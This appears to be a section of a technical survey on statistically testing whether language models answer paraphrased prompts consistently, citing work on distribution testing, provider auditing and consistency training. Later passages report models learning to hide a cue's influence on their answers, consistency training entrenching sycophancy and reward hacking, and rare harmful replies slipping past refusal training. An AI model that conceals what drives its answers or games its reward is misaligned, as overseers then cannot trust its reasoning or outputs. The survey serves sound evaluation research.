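Testing is much cheaper than estimating when there are 1,000 possible outputs. The method that Chan and colleagues propose needs only the number of times that each output appeared. If output i appeared Xᵢ times for one wording and Yᵢ times for the other, its score is

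((Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ) ÷ (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

An output that appeared twice for one wording and never for the other scores 1, and an output that appeared once for each scores −1. The tester adds up the scores and concludes that the distributions differ if the total is above a threshold. If the distributions are equal, two appearances of an output are equally likely to come from the same wording or from different ones, so these scores cancel out on average. The tester can therefore detect a difference with far less data than it would need to estimate any single probability well.

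An output that appears only once scores zero, so the method depends on repeats. Repeats are common with 1,000 possible outputs, but two long texts sampled from a model at an ordinary temperature are almost never identical, so nearly every score is zero and the tester learns little.

A tester who compares many pairs of wordings needs to be right much more often than two times in three. The simple way is to repeat the test and take the majority verdict, but this doubles the number of samples needed when the acceptable error falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) gives a test that uses fewer samples. When there are many possible outputs, it needs only about 26% to 41% more samples for the same improvement in accuracy, but for yes/no questions the saving mostly disappears.

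### Paying for a tolerance

All these figures are for telling exact equality from a clear difference. They don't cover two wordings whose distributions differ slightly, as a real model's nearly always do. Testers need a method that passes distributions no more than ε₁ apart and fails those at least ε₂ apart, with either verdict acceptable in between.

This can be far more expensive. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, calculated the extra cost to within a factor of about log n. With r = ε₁ ÷ ε₂², the extra number of samples is at most about

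n × max(r, r²)

and at least about that number divided by log n. Suppose a tester wants to pass wordings with a total variation distance of up to 0.025 and fail those with a distance of 0.05 or more. Then ε₁ is 0.05, ε₂ is 0.1 and r is 5. With 1,000 possible answers, the tolerance adds between 3,600 and 25,000 samples to the 3,200 needed without it. With a million possible answers, it adds between 2 and 25 million to about 215,000.

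Without a tolerance, any reliable sign of a difference is enough to fail the pair, but with one, the tester has to measure how large the difference is, which is almost as hard as estimating the distributions. Halving both limits doubles r, so in this example the upper figure quadruples.

The effect of allowing a tolerance depends on how distance is measured. The tester can calculate the corrected difference from agreement and self-agreement. When distance is the square root of this difference, Chan and colleagues proved that a tolerance increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. The number of samples depends on self-agreement and the size of the difference to detect, with no separate term for the number of possible answers. But the corrected difference shrinks as answers become more varied, so for free text the tester would have to detect an extremely small difference.

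### Comparing free text position by position

Nobody can compare the complete distributions of long replies by sampling. Practical tests reduce each reply to certain features and check whether those features differ between the two groups. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind to find out whether companies that sell access to open models are serving the models they advertise. They sent the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy. For paraphrases, a tester could send two wordings to one model instead:

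1. Sample about ten replies to each wording, for each of 20 to 25 questions.
2. For every two replies to the same question, count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the similarity score, and Gao and colleagues call it a Hamming kernel.
3. Average the scores for pairs within each wording and for pairs across the two wordings. Add the two averages within wordings and subtract twice the average across them.
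4. Shuffle the replies to each question between the wordings many times and repeat the calculation, to learn how large the result can be by chance.
5. Conclude that the distributions differ if the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The number in step 3 estimates the maximum mean discrepancy. It is the corrected difference, computed with a graded similarity score instead of exact matches. The graded score makes the test practical because it captures partial similarity, such as when two replies share 30 of their first 50 tokens. A test based on exact matches would treat those replies as different.

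Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with replies of up to 50 tokens. They compared each model with altered versions of itself, some with lower-precision parameters and others with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the model's. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit versions from the original 32-bit models. Tests that relied on exact matches lost power quickly as replies got longer.

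Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. To allow a small tolerance, they flagged a service only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. They also used the discrepancy to measure how far a service was from the original model, and one company's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

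Passing the test doesn't show that two distributions are equal, even with unlimited samples. Suppose one wording gets "John wins" or "Mary loses", each half the time, and the other gets "John loses" or "Mary wins", each half the time. Both wordings get "John" and "Mary" equally often at the first position, and "wins" and "loses" equally often at the second. The test compares only how often each token appears at each position, so the discrepancy is zero, even though replies to the first wording always favor John and replies to the second always favor Mary.

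Failing the test doesn't show that the meaning changed either. If the model begins its replies to one wording with "Well," every later token shifts by two positions, and otherwise identical replies may not match at any position. This matters more for paraphrases than for Gao and colleagues' purpose, since a reworded question can reasonably change the style of a reply.

Later tests showed that the method can also raise false alarms about the model itself. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, reported that the discrepancy between two copies of the same model can be quite large, even when one comes from a reputable provider. They attributed this to differences in the serving software. When they sent 100 prompts to several services with sampling turned off, the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

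The same study found that the test could miss real changes. It usually detected fewer than a fifth of cases when a provider had replaced a smaller model with a compressed version. It did better with larger models, but no better than chance when only 20% of the replies came from the compressed version. The test could also miss a wording that slightly changes one reply in five.

Sending both wordings to the same service avoids most of the problem of software differences, but only if the provider uses the same setup for all requests. Alternating between the wordings, which protects against changes in server load, also helps with software differences.

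### Comparing the meanings of free text

Counting tokens at each position is a crude way to compare replies that express the same idea differently. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare embeddings instead. Their test works as follows:

1. Sample k replies to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Calculate the similarity between the embeddings of every two replies to the original prompt. These scores show how much its replies vary by chance.
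3. Do the same for every pair made up of a reply to the original prompt and a reply to the altered one.
4. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores.
5. Pool the 2k replies, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 to 4. Do this many times, and count how often the divergence is at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling the replies requires no extra calls to the model. The tester must shuffle the replies rather than the similarity scores, which are not independent because each reply contributes to many of them.

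Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the replies changed significantly with three of the four non-medical roles, such as a child or a comedian, but with none of the four medical roles. Smaller models showed no such pattern. For example, Mistral-7B's replies changed significantly when it played a doctor but not when it played a comedian.

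These results come from many tests, and Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cutoff by the number of tests. With eight roles per model, the cutoff would be about 0.6%. Judging from the reported ranges, only one of the five significant results for the two GPT models is certain to meet it: GPT-4's change when playing a comedian. The correction also means that a tester comparing 20 rewordings with the original needs about 400 answers per wording, instead of 210, to detect a difference as large as the one between the Fisher questions.

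Rauba and colleagues say a pass means only that the test found no change in meaning according to the chosen similarity score. Hoche and colleagues found that embeddings can give nearly the same score to two answers that disagree on the key fact, so a change from one wrong date to another could go undetected. They also found that changes were harder to detect in longer contexts.

The test can also miss a change for a reason that better embeddings would not fix. Suppose the original prompt gets "yes" half the time and the altered one always gets "yes". Two replies to the original match half the time, and so does a pair with one reply from each prompt. The two sets of scores therefore look alike, and the test detects almost no difference, although the total variation distance is 0.5. Swapping the roles of the prompts would reveal the change, because two replies to the altered prompt always match.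 Testers should therefore run the test in both directions, or use the maximum mean discrepancy, which includes the similarities within both groups.

### What log-probabilities buy

A tester who can see the model's log-probabilities needs far fewer samples. In the simplest case, where the answer is a single token, one call per wording gives the whole distribution of answers. With two calls, a tester would learn that the Fisher questions get "yes" with probabilities of 0.870 and 0.948, which would otherwise take hundreds of answers. This method has no sampling error, though rounding on the server still causes small errors.

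Yang and colleagues found that tests based on these probabilities were far more powerful than tests that counted changed answers. But the method works only if the next token determines the answer. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of "yes" depends on that reasoning, so the tester has to average over many samples of the reasoning.

For longer texts, log-probabilities let the tester score each sampled reply against both wordings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average over replies to x:

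𝔼[ ln P(text | x) − ln P(text | y) ]

To estimate it, the tester samples a reply to x, records its log-probability, and has the model calculate the log-probability of the same text after y. The average difference over many replies is an unbiased estimate, neither too high nor too low on average. For the Fisher questions, a "yes" contributes −0.086 and a "no" contributes 0.916, and the average weighted by how often each occurs is 0.044. The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.011 after 1,000 answers.

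A tester who can see the probabilities of all tokens at every position can avoid much of this noise. In the earlier example of 500-token texts, each token is a choice between two options, one of which has a probability of 50% under x and 50.1% under y. The divergence between whole texts is 0.001. A tester who used only the log-probabilities of the sampled texts would need roughly 7,700 texts to distinguish that from zero. Calculating the exact divergence at each position and adding up the results gives 0.001 from a single text.

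Total variation distance is even easier to estimate for long texts, because it can also be written as an average over replies to x:

TV = 𝔼[ max(0, 1 − P(text | y) ÷ P(text | x)) ]

Each sampled text contributes a number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as it does to matches, and 738 texts are enough to estimate the distance within 0.05 at 95% confidence, whether the texts have 5 tokens or 500. A tester who saw only the texts would need the impossibly large samples in the table. For the Fisher questions, a "yes" contributes 0 and a "no" contributes 1 − 0.052/0.130 = 0.6, so the average is 0.130 × 0.6 = 0.078, which equals the distance.

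These estimates compare exact texts. The distance between the distributions of final answers can't be larger than the distance between the distributions of texts, so a small text distance can confirm that the answer distributions are nearly equal. A large text distance may reflect only a difference in style, and the tester would then have to group replies by meaning and compare how often each answer occurs.

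Access is often the main obstacle. Of the 11 services Cai and colleagues listed as of March 2025, four, including Anthropic's and Mistral's, provided no log-probabilities. Two provided them only for a single token at each position, and the rest only for the 5 or 20 most likely tokens. Scoring a reply to x as a reply to y also requires a service that calculates log-probabilities for text the user supplies, not just text the model has written. The values shift slightly with the software version and type of chip, so a tester should score both wordings on the same system.

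### Checking every likely output

With full access to the probabilities, a tester can also go through the possible outputs one by one instead of sampling at random. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe a tool for this, LLMCHECKER, in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. PCTL is a logic for statements about how likely a system is to reach a certain kind of state, and HyperPCTL extends it to comparisons between runs.

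The user chooses a prompt, a maximum length and two limits, α and k. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches α, or until it has k of them. It then does the same for each resulting text, which produces a tree. A single state represents all the tokens it leaves out. A scoring program labels each text, for example by whether it contains more male or female words, and a standard model checker calculates the exact probability of reaching a given label within the tree.

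The trees grow quickly. Gross and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B with "The player won because" and examined the next five tokens, with α at 0.8 and k at 15. The tree had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The probability of male-leaning text was 0.0365. When they replaced "player" with synonyms in a similar three-token test, "athlete" and "champ" led to much higher probabilities than "contestant" and "jock".

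Such a result is exact only for the part of the tree that the tool explores. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each step, it may keep only 0.8⁵, or 33%, after five steps. The figure of 0.0365 is therefore a lower bound, and the true probability could exceed it by as much as the total probability of what the tool left out.

To confirm that two wordings have nearly the same distribution, the tester would have to build a tree for each and leave out very little of the probability. To omit less than 5% in total, the tester would have to keep 99% of the probability at each step for a text of 5 tokens, and 99.99% for one of 500 tokens. Even if the model had only two likely tokens at each step, there would be about 10^150 texts of 500 tokens. Exhaustive checking therefore suits short answers, such as a verdict or a category, where a few branches contain nearly all the probability.

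### From the tested paraphrases to the rest

For either requirement, a test result covers only the paraphrases tested. Two wordings may get identical distributions while a third gets a quite different one, and nobody can list every way to ask a question. But a tester can treat the paraphrases as a random sample and draw conclusions about the process that produced them.

In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) check whether further training has made a model worse at questions outside the training objective. A model may seem unharmed with one phrasing of a question and do badly with another, so they first search for a paraphrase that reveals a problem. If they find none, they draw new paraphrases from a fixed generator, such as a language model with a set prompt, and test them one by one.

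Each paraphrase either passes or fails. After t passes and no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of the generator's paraphrases that would pass is at least

0.05^(1/t)

After 10 passes this limit is 74%, after 59 it is 95%, and after 299 it is 99%, as for matching pairs, because the arithmetic is the same. The auditor may look at the limit after every paraphrase and stop at any point. Suppose the true share is 90%. The limit first exceeds 90% after 29 passes, and the chance of 29 passes in a row is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. Continuing can't raise the chance of a false claim, since any longer run of passes must begin with those 29.

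Under the rule, a single failure lowers the limit to zero. That suits an auditor looking for a hidden fault, who treats any failure as a discovery. For everyday consistency, where an occasional odd paraphrase is no surprise, it seems better to allow some failures and test more paraphrases.

The result also depends on the generator. An auditor can use several generators and report the lowest of their limits without lowering the confidence level, because only the limit for the worst generator has to be right. If users' phrasings differ from the generators', Wang, Shi and colleagues prove that the limit falls by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of phrasings. With a distance of 0.1, a limit of 95% becomes 85%. But if half of users' questions contain typos, slang or background details that the generator never produces, the distance is at least 0.5 and the limit drops to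 45% or less. The audit does not measure this distance, so the auditor has to justify an estimate of it, perhaps by comparing the generated paraphrases with real questions.

Checking agreement across paraphrases takes little extra work, because the tester can draw a new paraphrase for each pair. 59 matching pairs then support a claim about agreement averaged over the generator's paraphrases. That average can be high even if a few wordings always get a different answer.

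For distributional equality, every paraphrase needs its own test. Wang, Shi and colleagues could read the probability of each answer directly, so each paraphrase gave a clear pass or fail. A tester who sees only the answers has to estimate these probabilities, so a test can fail even when they are equal. If each test has an 80% chance of confirming equality when it is true, the chance that all 59 tests succeed is about two in a million. For a yes/no question with an 87% "yes" rate and a tolerance of 0.05, raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,900 answers per wording in each test. If the tester collects new answers for both wordings in each test, 59 paraphrases take about 220,000 answers, compared with 118 for the agreement test.

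## Which requirement suits which task

Checking distributional equality across 59 paraphrases can take nearly 2,000 times as many answers as checking agreement, so testers need to know when agreement is enough. That depends on how people use the outputs.

### Questions with one right answer

A user who asks for the boiling point of ethanol in two ways and gets two different numbers knows that at least one is wrong. Trace-pair agreement tests for this problem directly, but a model may satisfy distributional equality even if it gives the right number only 60% of the time for each wording.

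When a question has one right answer, high accuracy guarantees high agreement, because two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong. If each wording gets the right answer 97% of the time, the answers match at least 94% of the time. But a model can agree with itself and still be inaccurate. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) asked a small Qwen model whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, phrasing each question in ten ways. Two phrasings got the same answer 85% of the time, but the model averaged 11 out of 100 on F1, which here measures how well it finds the cases where the answer is "yes", probably because it said "no" to nearly everything.

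Agreement is most useful when nobody has an answer key, as in metamorphic testing. A tester with an answer key should measure the accuracy of each wording. Comparing distributions can still help find the cause of errors. If two wordings each get the right answer 60% of the time, switching between them won't help, but a majority vote over several answers probably will. If one gets it 90% of the time and the other 30%, the second wording is causing many of the errors.

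### Open-ended writing

People who ask for ideas usually want different ones each time. Two answers to the same request can't match more often than the most likely answer occurs, so a model with 95% agreement would have to give almost everyone who asked for a poem the same one. Models already repeat themselves a lot, as Jiang and colleagues found with metaphors about time.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in creative output comes from the prompt and how much from sampling. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples for each model-prompt pair. They rated the originality of the ideas with an automated scorer and counted the ideas in each reply.

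| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Sampling, with the same model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Some prompts suiting some models better | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The first row doesn't apply to someone who uses only one model. If we count the last row as an effect of the prompt, prompts account for 82% of the remaining variation in originality but only 31% of that in the number of ideas. A test of agreement on the number of ideas would therefore mostly penalize sampling variation. Comparing distributions would isolate the effect of the prompt.

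These figures probably overstate the effect of rewording. Only four of the ten prompts were minor variants, such as a paraphrase or a version with typos. Others gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas, which is effectively a different request.

Agreement still matters for parts of a creative text. A shop that asks for a hundred descriptions of a lamp wants variety in the prose but the same price and height in all of them. A tester can extract those facts and require agreement on them, while comparing only the distributions of features such as length and tone.

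### Decisions about people

When a model helps to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, a natural standard is individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define for classifiers that may decide at random. The classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and for any two people x and y it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

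Here d measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the decision, and D measures how different their distributions are. If x and y are two wordings of the same application, d is zero and the condition becomes distributional equality. If the wording carries a little relevant information, a small d allows the distributions to differ slightly. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses total variation distance for D, so setting d to 0.02 lets two probabilities of approval differ by up to two percentage points.

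Dwork and colleagues call choosing d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization could propose a measure for public debate. Testers face a smaller version of this problem when they decide which applications count as paraphrases.

The case for agreement is that each person gets only one decision. A rejected applicant gains little from knowing that another wording had the same 50% chance. Random decisions also favor people who apply repeatedly. If every wording has a 10% chance of approval, someone who sends ten versions of an application has a 65% chance of at least one approval, even though the distributions are equal.

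Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study ways to replace random decisions with fixed ones. The simplest is to draw one random threshold between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose probability of approval is at least that high. Two applicants with probabilities of 50% and 52% get different decisions only if the threshold falls between them, which happens 2% of the time. With independent draws, they would get different decisions half the time. No other coupling makes two yes/no decisions agree more often than the shared threshold does, so applicants with nearly equal probabilities almost always get the same decision.

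The drawback of using one threshold for everyone is that if 1,000 applicants all have a 50% chance of approval, the lender approves either all of them or none. Giving each applicant a separate threshold keeps the number of approvals close to 500, but similar applicants again get different decisions half the time. The proposed compromise usually gives similar applicants the same threshold and dissimilar ones different thresholds.

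A lender that can see or estimate a language model's probability of approval could use any of these methods. But decisions that agree can be unfair if the probabilities are unfair, so the tester still has to compare distributions.

### Rare harmful outputs

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 0.01% of its replies to one wording of a request and in 0.1% of its replies to another. A million requests in each wording would produce about 100 dangerous replies to the first and 1,000 to the second.

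If we sort the replies into "dangerous" and "safe", a reply to one wording will match a reply to the other 99.89% of the time. A test of 299 pairs would find no mismatches 72% of the time, and the tester would correctly conclude that agreement is above 99%. Correcting for self-agreement doesn't help, because the average self-agreement is also 99.89%. The total variation distance is only 0.0009, so a limit on probability ratios works better here.

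Real models have rare failures of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. With sampling turned off, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Some of these may be mistakes by the model that judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe. The researchers also found that ordinary rewrites of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

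With plain sampling, detecting the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% would take about 10,600 replies per wording. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply to correct for the alteration. A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as one hundredth of a harmful reply. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

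A very strict agreement requirement would also catch the problem. When dangerous replies are rare, the mismatch rate is close to the sum of their rates under the two wordings, so 99.95% agreement would keep both rates below about 0.05%. But confirming that level of agreement takes nearly 6,000 matching pairs, and limiting the probability of harm for each wording directly would be simpler. Testers need such a limit anyway, because a model that always gave dangerous instructions would satisfy both consistency requirements.

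### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or editing files, and sees the result of each one before choosing the next. Even a small chance of disagreement at each step compounds over many steps. If two runs that have matched so far choose the same next action 95% of the time, they match throughout a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%.

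Often it doesn't matter if two runs take different paths. Suppose an agent that books trips has ten pairs of chores, such as checking the calendar and checking the weather, and does the two chores in each pair in a random order. Two runs will take the same path only about once in 1,000 tries, even if they always book the same trip. If the odds of each order don't depend on the user's wording, distributional equality holds even for the paths.

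Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score outcomes and paths separately. They ran agents built on 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. Their outcome score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This is self-agreement on a different scale, because two runs of an agent that succeeds with probability p have the same result with probability

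p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + ½(2p − 1)²

An outcome consistency score of 0 means the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, and 1 means the result never varies. With only five runs per task, an agent with even odds would still score 0.2 on average. Even so, outcome consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that varying paths make an agent harder to audit, though they accept that variation may be welcome in creative work. Matching paths may also seem desirable when a step is mandatory, such as checking a customer's identity before paying a refund. But a rule that every run must include the check seems better for this than a comparison between runs, since two runs that both skip the check agree on that step.

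The researchers measured sensitivity to wording by dividing the success rate with paraphrased instructions by the rate with the original ones. Models varied substantially on this measure, but it can miss large effects. An agent that solves half of the tasks only with the original wording and the other half only with the paraphrases gets a perfect score, although rewording changes every result. A tester should therefore compare success rates task by task.

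For a company that runs the same task every day, even agreement on the outcome is too weak a requirement, because an agent that always fails has perfect agreement. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead uses the probability that all of k runs succeed. An agent with a 90% success rate completes five runs in a row only 59% of the time.

### What training rewards

The choice matters more when developers train a model to meet a requirement, because training changes the distributions. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches a second answer sampled for the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. If the model says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, "yes" earns 0.6 on average and "no" earns 0.4. Training then makes "yes" more common, which raises its average reward further. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the same answer to a prompt.

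Rewarding matching answers to two wordings of a question has the same effect. If the wordings get "yes" 90% and 40% of the time, training mostly raises the 40% rate, and eventually both reach 100%.

A penalty for differences between distributions doesn't push a model towards certainty. If both wordings get "yes" 60% of the time, the penalty is zero and leaves them unchanged. If they get it 90% and 40% of the time, a penalty that treats them equally pulls both towards the average, 65%. Hejabi and colleagues prove this for swarm distillation, an earlier training method that uses the distribution for each wording as a target for the others. They show that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the targets equals the divergence from the targets' average, plus a constant that training can't change. That average may be a poor target. If one wording always gets the right answer and four others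 never do, the average gives the right answer only 20% of the time.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

The method that Hejabi and colleagues propose, Flip-Flop Consistency, combines the two approaches. It doesn't need correct answers for the training questions. For each question, the model scores the possible answers under 4 to 15 wordings, and the software finds the answer that most wordings favor. It skips the question if no answer wins more than half of them. Training then reduces the sum of two loss terms:

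1. **Consensus cross-entropy** is lower when every wording gives the majority answer a higher probability. Like a reward for agreement, it favors certainty.
2. **The alignment loss** compares distributions. It pulls the less confident and dissenting wordings towards the average distribution of those that most confidently favor the majority answer, and pulls the confident ones towards each other.

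The researchers tested the method on 11 sets of classification questions, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | Pairs of wordings that agree | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Consensus cross-entropy alone | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | 78.5% | 56.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the majority vote. The alignment loss adds 0.6 points to F1 and doesn't raise agreement. But the agreement measure uses only the top-ranked answer for each wording, so it can't show whether the distributions moved closer together.

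The method depends on the majority being right. On the questions about word meanings, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The researchers also used labeled questions to decide which version of each trained model to keep, so the results don't show how well the method works without labels.

### Training models to ignore cues

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that few researchers have trained models specifically for consistency. Much of the recent work that does so, known as consistency training, teaches models to ignore cues such as "I believe the answer is B". In one method, the model learns to give the same reply with the cue as without it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that this method and a version that matches the model's internal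 activations both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic and harder to trick into answering harmful requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the network.

Training on whole replies can have a side effect. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that it taught models to stop mentioning the cue even when the cue still changed their answer. Their alternative matches only the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer. If p is that rate with the cue and r the rate without it, a reply to the prompt with the cue earns

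−(p − r)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the reply gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. With p at 40% and r at 5%, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. When the rates are equal, every reply earns zero, however much the answers vary. For questions with several possible answers, the researchers propose adding up such rewards, which amounts to minimizing half the corrected difference between the two distributions.

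Rate matching reduced cue-following on new kinds of cue at least as much as training on whole replies did, and the models still mostly mentioned the cues. It needed only 64 training questions, but it required sampling 128 replies to each question with the cue and 128 without it.

Rate matching can also fail, because a model that ignores the question has equal distributions for every wording. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods on the same data in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. After rate matching, a small Gemma model answered D to 54% of multiple-choice questions that had no cue. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that might prevent this by keeping the rates without the cue near their starting values, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

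Gupta and colleagues also found that all four methods reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. This follows from the goal of giving the same answer with and without the cue. If a user's suggestion is sometimes evidence, the two prompts aren't quite equivalent, and either requirement will penalize a model for using that evidence.

Consistency training can also reinforce bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25% and usually got worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behavior that is stable across prompts and weakens behavior that is erratic. As a control, they trained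 models on their own most likely replies without selecting for consistency, and sycophancy didn't increase. Consistency training had almost no average effect on sycophancy in instruction-tuned Llama models, so the danger may be smaller for models that have already had ordinary safety training.

### Using both requirements

Correcting agreement for self-agreement is one way to combine the requirements without penalizing variety. But a model that flips a coin for every yes/no question would pass the corrected test, so the correction alone suits only tasks where variation is harmless.

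Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, show why the baseline matters. They asked 12 models survey questions about values, varying the random seed in one experiment and the tone and persona of the prompt in another. For 42% of the valid combinations of model and question, the two kinds of variation together exceeded the differences between models. Because they add the two kinds before making this comparison, the result doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the prompt's wording.

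The other way is to set a tolerance for the difference between distributions and a minimum self-agreement for each wording. Let s be the average self-agreement and t the total variation distance. The corrected difference is at most 2t², because the increases in probability across all answers add up to t, and so do the decreases. The agreement probability A therefore satisfies

A ≥ s − t²

If both wordings have a self-agreement of at least 0.90 and the distance between their answer distributions is at most 0.05, their answers match at least 89.75% of the time. Checking distributions takes extra work, but these limits guarantee nearly as much agreement as a 90% agreement requirement, and the tester can adjust them separately for each task.

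| Task | Minimum self-agreement | Limit on differences between wordings | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | High | Small distance between answer distributions | Accuracy, if there is an answer key |
| Open-ended writing | Only for stated facts | Small distance for features such as length | Variety |
| Decisions about people | High, for example through a shared threshold | Small difference in probability of approval | Which applications count as similar |
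| Rare harmful outputs | None | Limit on the probability ratio | Maximum probability of harm for each wording |
| Agents | High for outcomes, usually none for paths | Small difference in success rate on each task | Rules for every run, such as identity checks |

Separate limits on self-agreement and distance also help developers choose a remedy. If only self-agreement fails, a majority vote may be enough. If the distance is too large, they may need to train the model on more wordings or recheck the paraphrases.
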